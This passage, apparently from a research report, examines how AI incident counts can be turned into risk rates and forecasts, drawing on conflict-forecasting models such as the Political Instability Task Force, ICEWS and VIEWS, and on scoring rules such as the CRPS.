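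Small numbers explain some of the weak correlation. The AIID averaged fewer than one incident a month, while the state averaged about nine collisions. Even if the AIID recorded a random sample of the state's collisions, and the state's count typically varied by about five a month, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because whether a given month had zero, one or two AIID incidents would be largely luck. A fair test should therefore compare the observed 0.123 with about 0.4, not with 1. Yearly totals would be less noisy but would come too late for many warnings.

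The rules for assigning phases are also very sensitive to small numbers. One incident after two months without any counts as "rapid expansion". The two series also cover different things. The AIID's vehicle incidents include events outside California, crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires.

Even with these allowances, nobody could have used the AIID's monthly counts to reconstruct California's collision record. Abraham and colleagues conclude that software should not assign phases on its own, and propose panels of experts who would combine the counts with knowledge of the industry. They tried this themselves by reading the AIID's reports, and picked out three important dates: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023.

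Those dates make sense, but as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, they mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was. The same researchers had also analysed the state's data, so a better test would ask experts who had not seen those data to identify the phases, and then compare their answers with the official record.

### Crashes per mile

Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID's vehicle incidents by California's test mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate declined slightly over the period, which they took to suggest that the number of incidents was explained by more driving rather than greater danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the raw count was nearly flat, so there was little growth to explain. The rate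 also compares incidents from several states with miles driven only in California. And because the incidents came from news reports, a change in the probability that an incident is reported would still affect the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues give a stronger example using crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. Reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes involving injury or property damage nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

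The main weakness is the 2025 mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate from Waymo's published totals and its share of the industry. Their two estimates of that share were 49 and 68 percent, and they used the average. A 49 percent share would mean more total mileage and a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, while a 68 percent share would mean a rate of about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that driving became safer per mile holds for either estimate.

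### Deepfakes without a measure of use

No company or regulator counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues therefore estimated exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars on eight popular deepfake projects. Users star projects they like or want to find again. To allow for ageing software, they halved each star's weight every two years.

They then built a model that predicted the AIID's monthly deepfake incidents from these stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve for growth over time. They measured excess risk as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. This measure shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed higher through September 2025, the last month of data. Raw incident counts did not surge until 2023, which would make the adjusted measure a valuable early signal.

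The March 2022 date is less certain than it seems. In a sensitivity test, the shift moved to February 2022 when the weight of stars halved every six or twelve months, and to September 2021 when it halved every two years, even though the main analysis also used two years. Abraham and colleagues also identified the March 2022 date in hindsight, from data that ran until 2025. An analyst in spring 2022 would have had only a few months of slightly higher numbers and could not have known that they would last.

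GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. Someone can star a project and never run it, or make thousands of fake videos with a commercial app that has no GitHub page. This matters most for the latest period, February to September 2025, when the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. Stars had grown so much by then that the risk adjusted for stars was close to its long-term average.

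Adjusting for Google searches may also remove some of the real harm along with the extra reporting. Publicity can lead people to report more deepfakes, but a serious deepfake also causes people to search for the word. The curve for growth over time has a similar effect, because steadily rising harm becomes part of the prediction and no longer counts as excess.

Abraham and colleagues also looked for effects of 22 laws, company policies and other measures. They compared the three months before TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020 with the three months after, and found that risk fell significantly. The AIID averaged about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each period would normally have contained about one incident, which is too few to credit TikTok with a reduction in deepfakes.

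### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoid relying on incident counts where better evidence exists. Once they have a precise question, they estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Their figure of 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025 is one part of such a comparison. The exposure is the total number of conversations in which someone in the United States sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

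| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

By one estimate, the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI puts the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15 percent. If that share held for all 243 million people, about 365,000 of them would show such signs each week.

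Based on OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations, an estimated 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. All of the improvement therefore came in the last five months of 2025.

The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- OpenAI's 0.15 percent, published in October 2025, was also right for earlier months and for other companies' users.
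- Each of these users had one relevant conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a good guide to how many people use each chatbot, and about 18 percent of users are American.
- The number of users rose in a straight line between the published figures.
- OpenAI's difficult test conversations resemble real ones.
- Other companies' chatbots gave bad answers as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time.

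Many errors in the number of users would hardly affect the harmful share. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations by multiplying relevant conversations by the share of bad answers, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones gives back that share, averaged over the year. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore reflects OpenAI's test results and is not independent evidence from the people who used chatbots.

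The last assumption is doubtful, because chatbots designed as companions may have improved less. Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 65 percent of conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved. The harmful share would still have fallen to about 0.42, but there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. The finding that the harmful share fell is therefore fairly robust, as long as OpenAI's tests reflect real use.

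Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", in which exposure rises while harm per exposure falls. Their other categories are "escalating", when both rise, "concentrating", when exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding", when both fall. To allow for uncertainty, they simulate many possible values around each estimate, assuming that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5.

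With those inputs, the rate falls in about 82 percent of simulations, rises in about 14 percent, and barely changes in the rest. The method uses the gap between the first two percentages to measure confidence and labels the remainder "unclassifiable". The final result is 58.6 percent mitigating, 9.8 percent escalating and 31.6 percent unclassifiable. These figures are rough, partly because the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates use the same number of users.

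A mitigating label could also mislead someone responsible for suicide prevention, because the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn readers to consider the underlying numbers alongside the label.

Their figures also fill in the identity for a real case. AIID entries about individual people tripled, from two to six. Exposure also tripled, but the harmful share fell to 56% of its earlier level, so recorded cases per harmful conversation must have risen by a factor of about 1.8 (3 × 0.56 × 1.8 ≈ 3). Lawsuits and press attention could explain that rise, or harmful conversations might have become more likely to end in serious injury. With only eight cases over two years, it could also be chance.

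### Harms with no usable denominator

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three other harms, including AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's annual data breach reports, breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. The size of most victims was unknown, and different organisations contributed data each year, so the fall among large firms might not be real. Nobody had a reliable count of attempted attacks either.

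Mengesha and colleagues had similar trouble with wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, but only those that reached the courts or the press. American state and local police carry out most facial-recognition searches, and there is no systematic count of them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many places use the technology by extending data that ended in 2020. That estimate is a poor guide to how often officers use it, since one police department might run ten searches a year and another ten thousand.

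The third case was investment fraud using deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. The FBI had no comparable figure for 2024, and many victims would not know whether a video was fake. Older surveys suggest that only about 5 percent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, so a small change in victims' willingness to complain could look like a large change in fraud.

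Deliberate harms are especially hard to divide by exposure, because most failed attempts leave no public record. For investment fraud, Mengesha and colleagues could have divided complaints by the number of American adults online, about 249 million. But that number has barely changed since 2023, so the trend would look almost the same. They would need to know how many people received a fraudulent offer, including those who ignored it. Without that number, a rise in complaints could mean criminals were contacting more people or their deepfakes had become more convincing.

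## How forecasts of instability and of AI incidents are built

Forecasting from a trend, even a correctly measured one, requires deciding whether it will continue. Conflict forecasters use two kinds of information to do this. Structural indicators that change slowly, such as a country's type of government or infant mortality rate, help them identify where the risk is high. They use news events, which change from week to week, to judge when a crisis might be close.

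### Four variables and two years' notice

The Political Instability Task Force's global model uses only structural indicators. Goldstone and colleagues tried to predict which stable countries would become unstable two years later. They counted as instability civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides and political mass killings, and "adverse regime changes", which were mostly sharp turns from democracy towards authoritarian rule. If a country had a second crisis less than five years after the first ended, they treated the two as one episode.

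Between 1955 and 2003, instability began in only 1.9 percent of country-years (141 episodes in about 7,500). Goldstone's team had suitable data for 117 of these onsets. For each one, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, a method borrowed from medical research on rare diseases. If an African country's crisis began in 1969, its three controls had to be African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four came from 1967. If the team had instead compared the onsets with a random sample of stable years from around the world, the model might mainly have reflected the fact that Africa had more wars than Europe.

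After testing a long list of variables, they kept four:

- the type of government, in five categories;
- infant mortality, relative to the world average that year;
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major civil or ethnic conflicts;
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

They estimated the weight of each variable with conditional logistic regression, which compares countries only with others in their matched group. Each country gets a score:

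score = regime points + 1.59 × infant mortality + 3.09 × conflict in four or more neighbours + 0.66 × discrimination

The model uses the logarithm of infant mortality and codes the last two variables as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A full autocracy gets 0 regime points, a full democracy 0.98, a partial autocracy 1.85 and most partial democracies 1.83. But a partial democracy with "factionalism", where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, gets 3.61. Thailand before its 2006 coup is an example.

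If exactly one of four matched countries, A to D, has a crisis, the probability that it is A is:

P(A) = e^score(A) ÷ (e^score(A) + e^score(B) + e^score(C) + e^score(D))

Suppose the four countries have the same infant mortality and fewer than four neighbours in conflict. A is a factional partial democracy that discriminates against a minority. B is a partial autocracy, C and D are full autocracies, and none of the three discriminates. A's score is then 4.27 higher than C's or D's, and the probability that A is the country in crisis is 71.5 ÷ (71.5 + 6.4 + 1 + 1), or about 89 percent.

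Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a factional partial democracy as in a full autocracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.5 to 101, but even the lower bound is large.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the dataset behind this category counts some low-level violence as a sign of factionalism, so the model might partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type barely changed. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but coders who knew that a country had later collapsed might still have been more inclined to see factionalism there.

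### What 80 percent accuracy means

The model ranks countries by score, and the researchers chose a cut-off that made the error rates for onsets and stable controls roughly equal. In a typical run, the model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls.

A government that used the model would still get many false alarms, because onsets are rare. About 19 onsets would occur in 1,000 ordinary country-years. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 15 of them, along with about 179 country-years without an onset. In the team's own test on 1995 to 2004, 18 of the 21 onsets occurred in countries the model had ranked in the top fifth for risk.

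The matched sample also makes a crisis look far more likely than it is. One in four of its countries had a crisis, or odds of 1 to 3, compared with about 1 to 52 across all country-years. Goldstone and colleagues therefore re-estimated the model with ordinary logistic regression and corrected for the true frequency. The correction divides the odds by about 17, so a 50 percent chance of crisis in the sample becomes a 5 or 6 percent chance.

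The model is much better at identifying which countries are at risk than at predicting when a crisis will begin. When the researchers used data from four years before each onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75 percent. That helps users who want a long lead time, but it also means that a country four years from a crisis looks much like one two years from it. The researchers estimate that almost half of the countries that entered the highest-risk tenth had a crisis within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. The model could help an aid ministry choose where to work over the next decade, but not help an embassy decide when to evacuate.

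The same four variables forecast both civil wars and the failure of democracies, although discrimination helped only with civil wars. The researchers had expected to need complicated models, and a different one for each kind of crisis. Neural networks did not do substantially better. Inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil added nothing significant.

### Forecasting the next few months

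A set of slides by the ICEWS project director, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) Computational Social Science Experimental Proving Ground* (O'Brien 2008), describes the system's first tests. Competing teams received data on 29 countries in Asia, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean for 1998 to 2004. They then had to forecast events in 2005 and 2006, using none of the data for those years, which DARPA had held back.

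The slides define the five events that ICEWS forecasts. A rebellion seeks autonomy or independence, while an insurgency seeks to overthrow the central government. Ethnic or religious violence is not specifically directed at the government. A domestic political crisis is serious opposition that falls short of rebellion or insurgency, and an international crisis involves conflict or rising tension between states.

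A probability of at least two-thirds counted as a forecast that the event would happen, one-third or less as a forecast that it would not, and anything in between as no forecast. In an example for Bangladesh in early 2005, the probability of a domestic political crisis was 1.0000, which counted as a forecast that one would happen, but the probability of an international crisis was 0.4657, which counted as no forecast. If DARPA left cases with no forecast out of the scores, the results would look better than those of a model that had to produce a forecast every time.

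DARPA set its benchmarks in advance:

| Phase | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on past data | over 80% | 80% | 70% | 1 to 6 months |
| 2, in real time | over 85% | 80% | 70% | 1 to 3 months |
| 3, in real time | over 85% | 80% | 70% | 1 month |

A precision of 70 percent allows three false alarms in every ten warnings, whereas the task force's model would produce about twelve false alarms for each correct warning. But ICEWS had an easier task in one respect. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, records whether each event was occurring in a given country and month, not only when it began. A model could therefore score well by forecasting that existing rebellions would continue.

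Only Lockheed Martin's team passed the first phase. It met the benchmarks for an index of overall intensity and for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence. DARPA counted only each team's best three event types, so weaker results on domestic and international crises did not disqualify it.

The winning system combined models from several universities. Some were statistical, including one that used trade, travel and social similarity between countries. Others simulated the behaviour of leaders and groups in a few difficult countries. Lockheed Martin combined their scores with another statistical model, a Bayesian network, because each model had different weaknesses. O'Brien reports that when one model missed a rebellion, another picked it up, except in Bangladesh. Several of these models used event data, but Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time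 Political Event Data*, stresses that event data were only one of the approaches.

A model of rebellion by Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, shows how structural indicators and events can work together. In simplified notation:

P(rebellion) = logit⁻¹(α + β₁ × government hostility + β₂ × opposition hostility + other factors)

The two hostility measures count events in the news in which the government threatens, rejects or criticises opposition groups, or in which those groups do the same to the government. The other factors include how close the next election is. The function logit⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability. For example, if the sum rises from −4 to −3, the probability rises from 1.8 to 4.7 percent.

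The values of α, β₁ and β₂ depend on how many ethnic groups the government excludes from power, so an exchange of threats can raise the estimated risk more in one country than in another. Ward and colleagues found that such disputes rarely led to rebellion and were most likely to do so where one or two groups were excluded. The parties can settle disputes through politics if no group is excluded, and excluded groups may find it hard to coordinate if there are many of them.

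### Separating where from when

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) made this division explicit in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, from a project for the task force. They used 45 cases between 2001 and 2014 to forecast the removal of leaders by coups, revolts and other irregular means. One part of their model estimates whether a country is at risk, mainly from slow-changing indicators such as wealth and regime type. The other estimates how soon a leader might fall in a country at risk, using signs such as growing protests.

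In a simplified example, a country has a 30 percent chance of belonging to the at-risk group, and leaders in that group have a 4 percent chance of losing power this month. The forecast is 0.30 × 0.04, or 1.2 percent. If protests raise the 4 percent chance to 8 percent, the forecast doubles to 2.4 percent. In a country with only a 1 percent chance of being at risk, the same protests would raise the forecast from 0.04 to 0.08 percent, which is still too low for anyone to act on.

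Combining the two kinds of data does not guarantee a useful forecast. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy used both in one logistic regression to forecast crises in 25 countries for every half-month. The model was usually more than 90 percent accurate, but its precision and recall were too low and too inconsistent. Crises occurred in about 6 percent of the periods, so a forecaster who always predicted calm would have been about 94 percent accurate. To find out what event data add to structural indicators, researchers have to run the same model with and without the event data, as a team working on cyberattacks has since done.

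### From one number to a range

VIEWS forecasts monthly death tolls for whole countries. In Africa and the Middle East, it also forecasts them for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres (PRIO, *VIEWS*). The squares matter because an aid organisation working in one province may learn little from a national total.

Like the ICEWS team, the VIEWS team combines many models. *ViEWS* describes the original system, in which each model represents a theme from conflict research. *ViEWS 2020* reports a revised system that weights the models better and lets some specialise in the near future and others in the more distant future. A common way to combine models, explained in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, bases each model's weight on how well it predicted an earlier period. If three models put the risk at 2, 10 and 6 percent and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined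 forecast is 5.2 percent.

A single number is a poor forecast of conflict deaths because most places have none. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, found zero deaths in 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of the monthly records for grid squares. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 percent chance of two deaths or a 1 percent chance of 120. The second is much more important as a warning, but the average is the same for both. PRIO's forecast of 4,300 deaths in Sudan was also a central estimate.

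Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams of researchers to submit a range of possible death tolls for each place and month, as 15 to 1,000 random draws. If 10 of 1,000 draws exceed 100 deaths, the forecast gives a 1 percent chance of more than 100. To produce its draws, a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich first estimated the chance of any deaths, then the likely number if there were some. With a 5 percent chance of any deaths, 950 of the 1,000 draws would be zero.

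A team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology took a much simpler approach and used each country's own recent death tolls as the range. That method is easy to understand, but it cannot predict a change in the trend.

### Projecting the AI Incident Database to 2030

The best-known conflict forecasts use data on at least some possible causes of conflict. By contrast, a hackathon team's January 2026 projection of AI incidents relies almost entirely on past counts. The team forecast that the AIID would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

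They used incidents from the 1990s to 2025, sorted by type of risk with MIT's labels. Because the count for the latest year was incomplete, they scaled it up using the usual monthly pattern of reports. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. With a break in 2021, when the count began to rise faster, such a model has this form:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021, or 0 before then)

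The logarithm makes the expected count grow by a constant percentage each year, and c allows that percentage to change after 2021. The team also gave recent years more weight.

A sixfold rise over five years is growth of about 43 percent a year, and an elevenfold rise is about 62 percent. The 50 percent a year that TIME reported for 2022 to 2024 would produce a 7.6-fold rise over five years, so the projection is close to a simple extension of the recent trend.

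A second model, a logistic regression, forecasts what share of the total each type of risk will make up. Multiplying the total by each share gives the number of incidents of each type. The fastest growth is in malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety. The team gave extra weight to types that had recently surged, which improves the forecast if those incidents have really become more common. But if Atherton has just searched one country's press for election deepfakes, the extra weight could extend the rise caused by that search to 2030.

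The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions and took a range meant to contain the true count nine times out of ten. They adjusted its width using the model's errors for 2022 to 2024, but three years is a short record for judging a forecast five years ahead. The range also cannot account for every event that might break the trend, such as the loss of the AIID's lead editor.

As the team acknowledges, the forecast covers recorded incidents, not all AI harm. It does not separate the amount of use, the harm per use and the probability of reporting, so a 7.5-fold rise could come from three times the use and 2.5 times the reporting, or from twice the use with each use 3.75 times as dangerous. A regulator would respond very differently in these two cases.

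The forecast also depends on whether editors can keep up. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and more in 2025, so a sixfold rise would mean at least 1,400 a year by 2030. That is nearly as many as the database had numbered in total by July 2026. The projection might help the AIID decide how many editors to recruit, but it is less useful as an early warning because it does not identify which hospitals, banks or countries face the greatest risk.

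### Forecasting which organisations will suffer a cyberattack

Research on cyberattacks has come closer to the methods of conflict forecasting. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a particular organisation would suffer a publicly reported incident within 30 days. They started with a database of more than 15,700 incidents and used a second database to correct the dates of 4,700. Half of those corrections moved the date by 25 days or more, which shows how easily wrong dates can distort a 30-day forecast.

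For each organisation, their software searched news articles and podcast transcripts from the previous nine months with six questions. One was whether the organisation and similar companies were at risk of cyberattack, and others were about new regulations, controversies, and conflicts between the organisation's country and other countries. The software gave the most relevant passages to Llama 2, a language model whose training data ended in September 2022, so it could not have read about the 2024 and 2025 attacks used in the test. The researchers trained a small classifier to turn the model's internal numerical representation of the text into a risk score, rather than asking Llama 2 to write a forecast.

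They compared this with indicators of an organisation's network security, such as untrusted website certificates, badly configured servers and addresses listed as known sources of spam or attacks. Most of these resemble structural indicators, since they suggest that an organisation is poorly defended without showing that anyone is about to attack it.

The study's main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen victim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent.

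| Information used | AUC, 30 days ahead | AUC, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| News and podcasts, with GDELT | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| Network indicators | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| All of these | 81.3% | 78.6% |

Adding news to the network indicators improved the score by 3.8 percentage points at 30 days but only 1.3 points at one year. This fits the idea that news is most useful for timing, although the two tests also used different training periods. News and podcasts alone scored 71.4 percent. Adding GDELT's event data raised that by only 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Perhaps the language model had already extracted most of the useful information from the articles.

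News helped forecast attacks by governments and activists more than attacks by criminals, who may target whoever is vulnerable. By the same reasoning, news would be more promising for forecasting political deepfakes than ordinary voice-cloning fraud.

The exact scores may be unreliable. Fesenko and colleagues measured several network indicators in December 2024, after many of the attacks the indicators were meant to predict. Some organisations may have repaired their systems after being attacked, which would make the indicators look less useful than they are. About 8 percent of the corrected records the team checked still had the wrong date. If a recorded date was too late, the news treated as coming before the attack could have included reports of it. Victims made up 42 percent of the sample, so the scores would need adjusting before anyone could read them as real probabilities, as with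 the task force's matched countries.

### What a structural model of AI harm would need

The cyber study used a list of organisations, including some that had no incident. A structural model of AI harm would need a similar list. For accidents, a sensible unit might be one AI system in one workplace for one month, such as the software a hospital uses to decide which patients to see first. For deliberate harm, the unit should probably be the target, such as a bank, because nobody can list all the criminals who might clone a customer's voice.

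For the hospital, the slow indicators might include the number of patients, how the software performed in tests and whether a nurse must approve its decisions. A new version of the software or a sudden rise in staff complaints could be a fast signal. For the bank, the model could use the rules for approving large transfers, along with reports of fraud at other banks. Forecasters would have to record all of this before the harm occurred.

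They could then copy the task force's method. For each hospital where the software injured a patient, they could choose three similar hospitals that used such software without a recorded injury, and compare all four as they were six months before the injury. AI systems change too quickly for researchers to collect decades of data, as Goldstone and colleagues did, but a few years of records from thousands of hospitals might provide enough cases. Driverless cars have better records, but there are fewer companies to compare, and Waymo does much of the driving.

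Finding reliable controls would be the hardest part. A civil war with 1,000 deaths rarely escapes notice, so the task force could be fairly confident that its stable countries were stable. A hospital with no recorded AI injury, however, may have failed to notice one. If large hospitals investigate errors more carefully, forecasters could wrongly conclude from the model that large hospitals use AI more dangerously. They could reduce this problem by having the same reviewers check a random sample of patient files at every hospital, including those that had reported no AI injuries.

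## How well the forecasts performed when tested

Because crises are rare, most of a model's warnings can be false alarms even if it classifies most countries correctly. Suppose a model covers 160 countries, and a new crisis begins in 2 percent of them each year, or 3.2 countries on average. If the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the countries heading for a crisis and 80 percent of the rest, it will issue about 34 warnings a year, of which about 31 will be false alarms.

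| | Crisis begins | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.6 | 31.4 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 125.4 | 126 |
| Total | 3.2 | 156.8 | 160 |

A government using this model would get a list of 34 countries, two or three of which would have a crisis. The model catches 80 percent of crises (its recall), but only 7.5 percent of its warnings come true (its precision).

A stricter cut-off would improve precision but lower recall. If it caught half of the crises and flagged 5 percent of the quiet countries, the list would shrink to about nine countries, and 17 percent of them would have a crisis. An aid ministry might prefer the longer list if it only reads up on each country, but it would need the shorter one if it has to send a mission to each.

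Calibration is separate from accuracy. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. In this example, a calibrated forecaster would give the flagged countries a 7.5 percent chance on average and the others 0.5 percent. Giving every flagged country an 80 percent chance because the model is "80 percent accurate" would mean predicting 27 crises. A forecaster who gave all 160 countries a 2 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish between countries.

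With only about three crises a year, it also takes a long time to find out how good a model is. Goldstone and colleagues' model placed 18 of 21 onsets (86 percent) in its top fifth, but with so few cases, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 97 percent.

### Retests of the task force's models

The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng published the first independent evaluation of the State Failure Task Force in 2001, in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*. They praised the task force's data but found that its predicted probabilities of state failure were much too high and that it had exaggerated its forecasting success. One major problem was that the task force had fitted its models to samples in which crises were far more common than in reality and had not corrected for this.

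A sample like that makes a model look better than it is. If 40 of the 160 countries in the example had crises, the same model would flag 32 of them and 24 of the other 120, so 57 percent of its warnings would come true instead of 7.5 percent. Goldstone's team made the simple correction for this in the 2010 model. King and Zeng also got better forecasts from the task force's data by using neural networks, but Goldstone's team later found that these hardly helped.

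Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues retested the 2010 model in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) and found that its predictive power varied a great deal over time. It was highest between 1995 and 2004, the decade Goldstone's team had used for its test, and relatively poor in more recent years.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracies as the most stable kind of government. But Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth had helped build and one of armed conflict built by a team under Hegre. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Because there are so few onsets in each decade, chance could also explain some of the variation in a single model's performance, but it is a less convincing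 explanation for similar problems in three models.

The 1995 to 2004 peak may be partly artificial. Goldstone's team fitted its models to data through 2003, so its choice of four variables probably drew on most of the test decade. Researchers can hold back the test years when estimating a model's weights and still let those years influence which variables they include.

### Leakage

Computer scientists call this kind of problem leakage, meaning that information from the test reaches the model beforehand. In a 2023 study of leakage in many scientific fields, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University used civil war prediction as their main example. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, the older method the task force used. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in every paper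 they checked that had reported a large advantage for the complex models. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

Leakage often came from how researchers filled gaps in their data. For example, a country's military spending might be missing for 2005, the year a civil war began there. Software that estimates the missing figure from the whole dataset, including the column that records wars, may fill in a high number because countries at war usually spend more. A model tested on 2005 then "predicts" the war from that number. Flexible models are better than simple ones at picking up such patterns, which would explain why leakage favoured complex models.

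Researchers can prevent this error by filling gaps in the training years without using data from the test years. Leakage through their own knowledge of what happened is harder to rule out. The surest way to do so is to forecast events that haven't happened yet.

### The first VIEWS competition

The VIEWS team organised a competition on that principle in 2020. Fifteen teams took part, according to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022). They had until 30 September 2020 to submit forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021, using data that ended in August. They also submitted forecasts for 2017 to 2019, because six months would contain few events. An independent committee, which included Weidmann, judged the results.

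Existing systems were fairly good at forecasting that violence would continue where it had recently occurred. The organisers therefore set a harder task, which was to forecast the change in monthly deaths in each African country or grid square. They measured the change in logarithms, so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counted the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. The no-change baseline simply forecast zero everywhere.

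Hegre and colleagues report that the no-change forecast beat most of the models in the competition on common measures of accuracy, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. One of the competition's main scores combined the size of the error with a penalty for forecasting a change in the wrong direction. For October 2020, the no-change forecast beat all nine country-level models on that score. At the level of grid squares, two teams beat it on one version of the score.

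Part of the reason is how the scores treat small errors. Suppose there is no change in nine countries and a rise of 2 in a tenth. The no-change forecast has an average error of 0.2. A model that cautiously forecasts a rise of 0.3 everywhere has an average error of 0.44, because it is slightly wrong about nine countries. If the organisers square each error before averaging, the cautious model scores better (0.37 against 0.40), because squaring gives more weight to the one large miss. Each forecast predicts the same change for every country, so neither identifies the one in danger.

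A few wars also had a large effect on the results. Fighting began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, after the deadline, and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. That war, an escalation in Mali and a lull in Mozambique dominated the changes in the test period, so a model that happened to do well on those three countries would have looked good overall.

The organisers also combined all the entries into one forecast, giving more weight to those that had done well on the 2017 to 2019 data. The combined forecast did better than the average entry but worse than the best individual models.

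### Scoring a range of outcomes

The second competition asked for ranges instead of single numbers. By the end of June 2024, the teams had submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. The organisers left a gap before each of these past years because conflict records always arrive late.

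A range is harder to score than a single number. The competition's main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible death toll x, it takes the probability F(x) that the forecast gave to x deaths or fewer. It compares this with 1 if the real toll was x or fewer, and with 0 if it was higher, then squares the differences and adds them up:

CRPS = sum over x of (F(x) − [1 if the real toll was x or fewer, otherwise 0])²

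Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of its error. Hegre and colleagues illustrate the measure with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101 deaths, while forecast B gives a 50 percent chance of no deaths and a 50 percent chance of 120.

| Real toll | Score of forecast A | Score of forecast B |
|---|---|---|
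| 0 deaths | 0.1² × 101 = 1.0 | 0.5² × 120 = 30 |
| 101 deaths | 0.9² × 101 = 81.8 | 0.5² × 101 + 0.5² × 19 = 30 |

If both outcomes were equally common, B would do better, averaging 30 against A's 41.4. But if 101 people died in only one month out of ten, A's average would fall to 9.1 while B's stayed at 30. Forecasters therefore get the best score, on average, by giving the probabilities they believe. Statisticians call such a score "proper".

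The competition had two secondary measures. The log score depends only on how much probability the forecast gave to the band containing the actual death toll, such as 26 to 50 deaths. It heavily penalises forecasts that treated that band as impossible. The interval score is based on the range that should contain the actual toll nine times out of ten. It adds the width of that range to 20 times the distance by which the toll fell outside it. Including the width prevents forecasters from scoring well simply by giving a very wide range.

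### The competition's benchmarks

Hegre and colleagues applied these measures to some very simple forecasts. One, which they called "conflictology", treated each of a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely in any future month. If a country had 10 quiet months and two months with 50 deaths, the forecast for each future month included a one-in-six chance of 50 deaths. Conflictology used no information about politics, the economy or the news.

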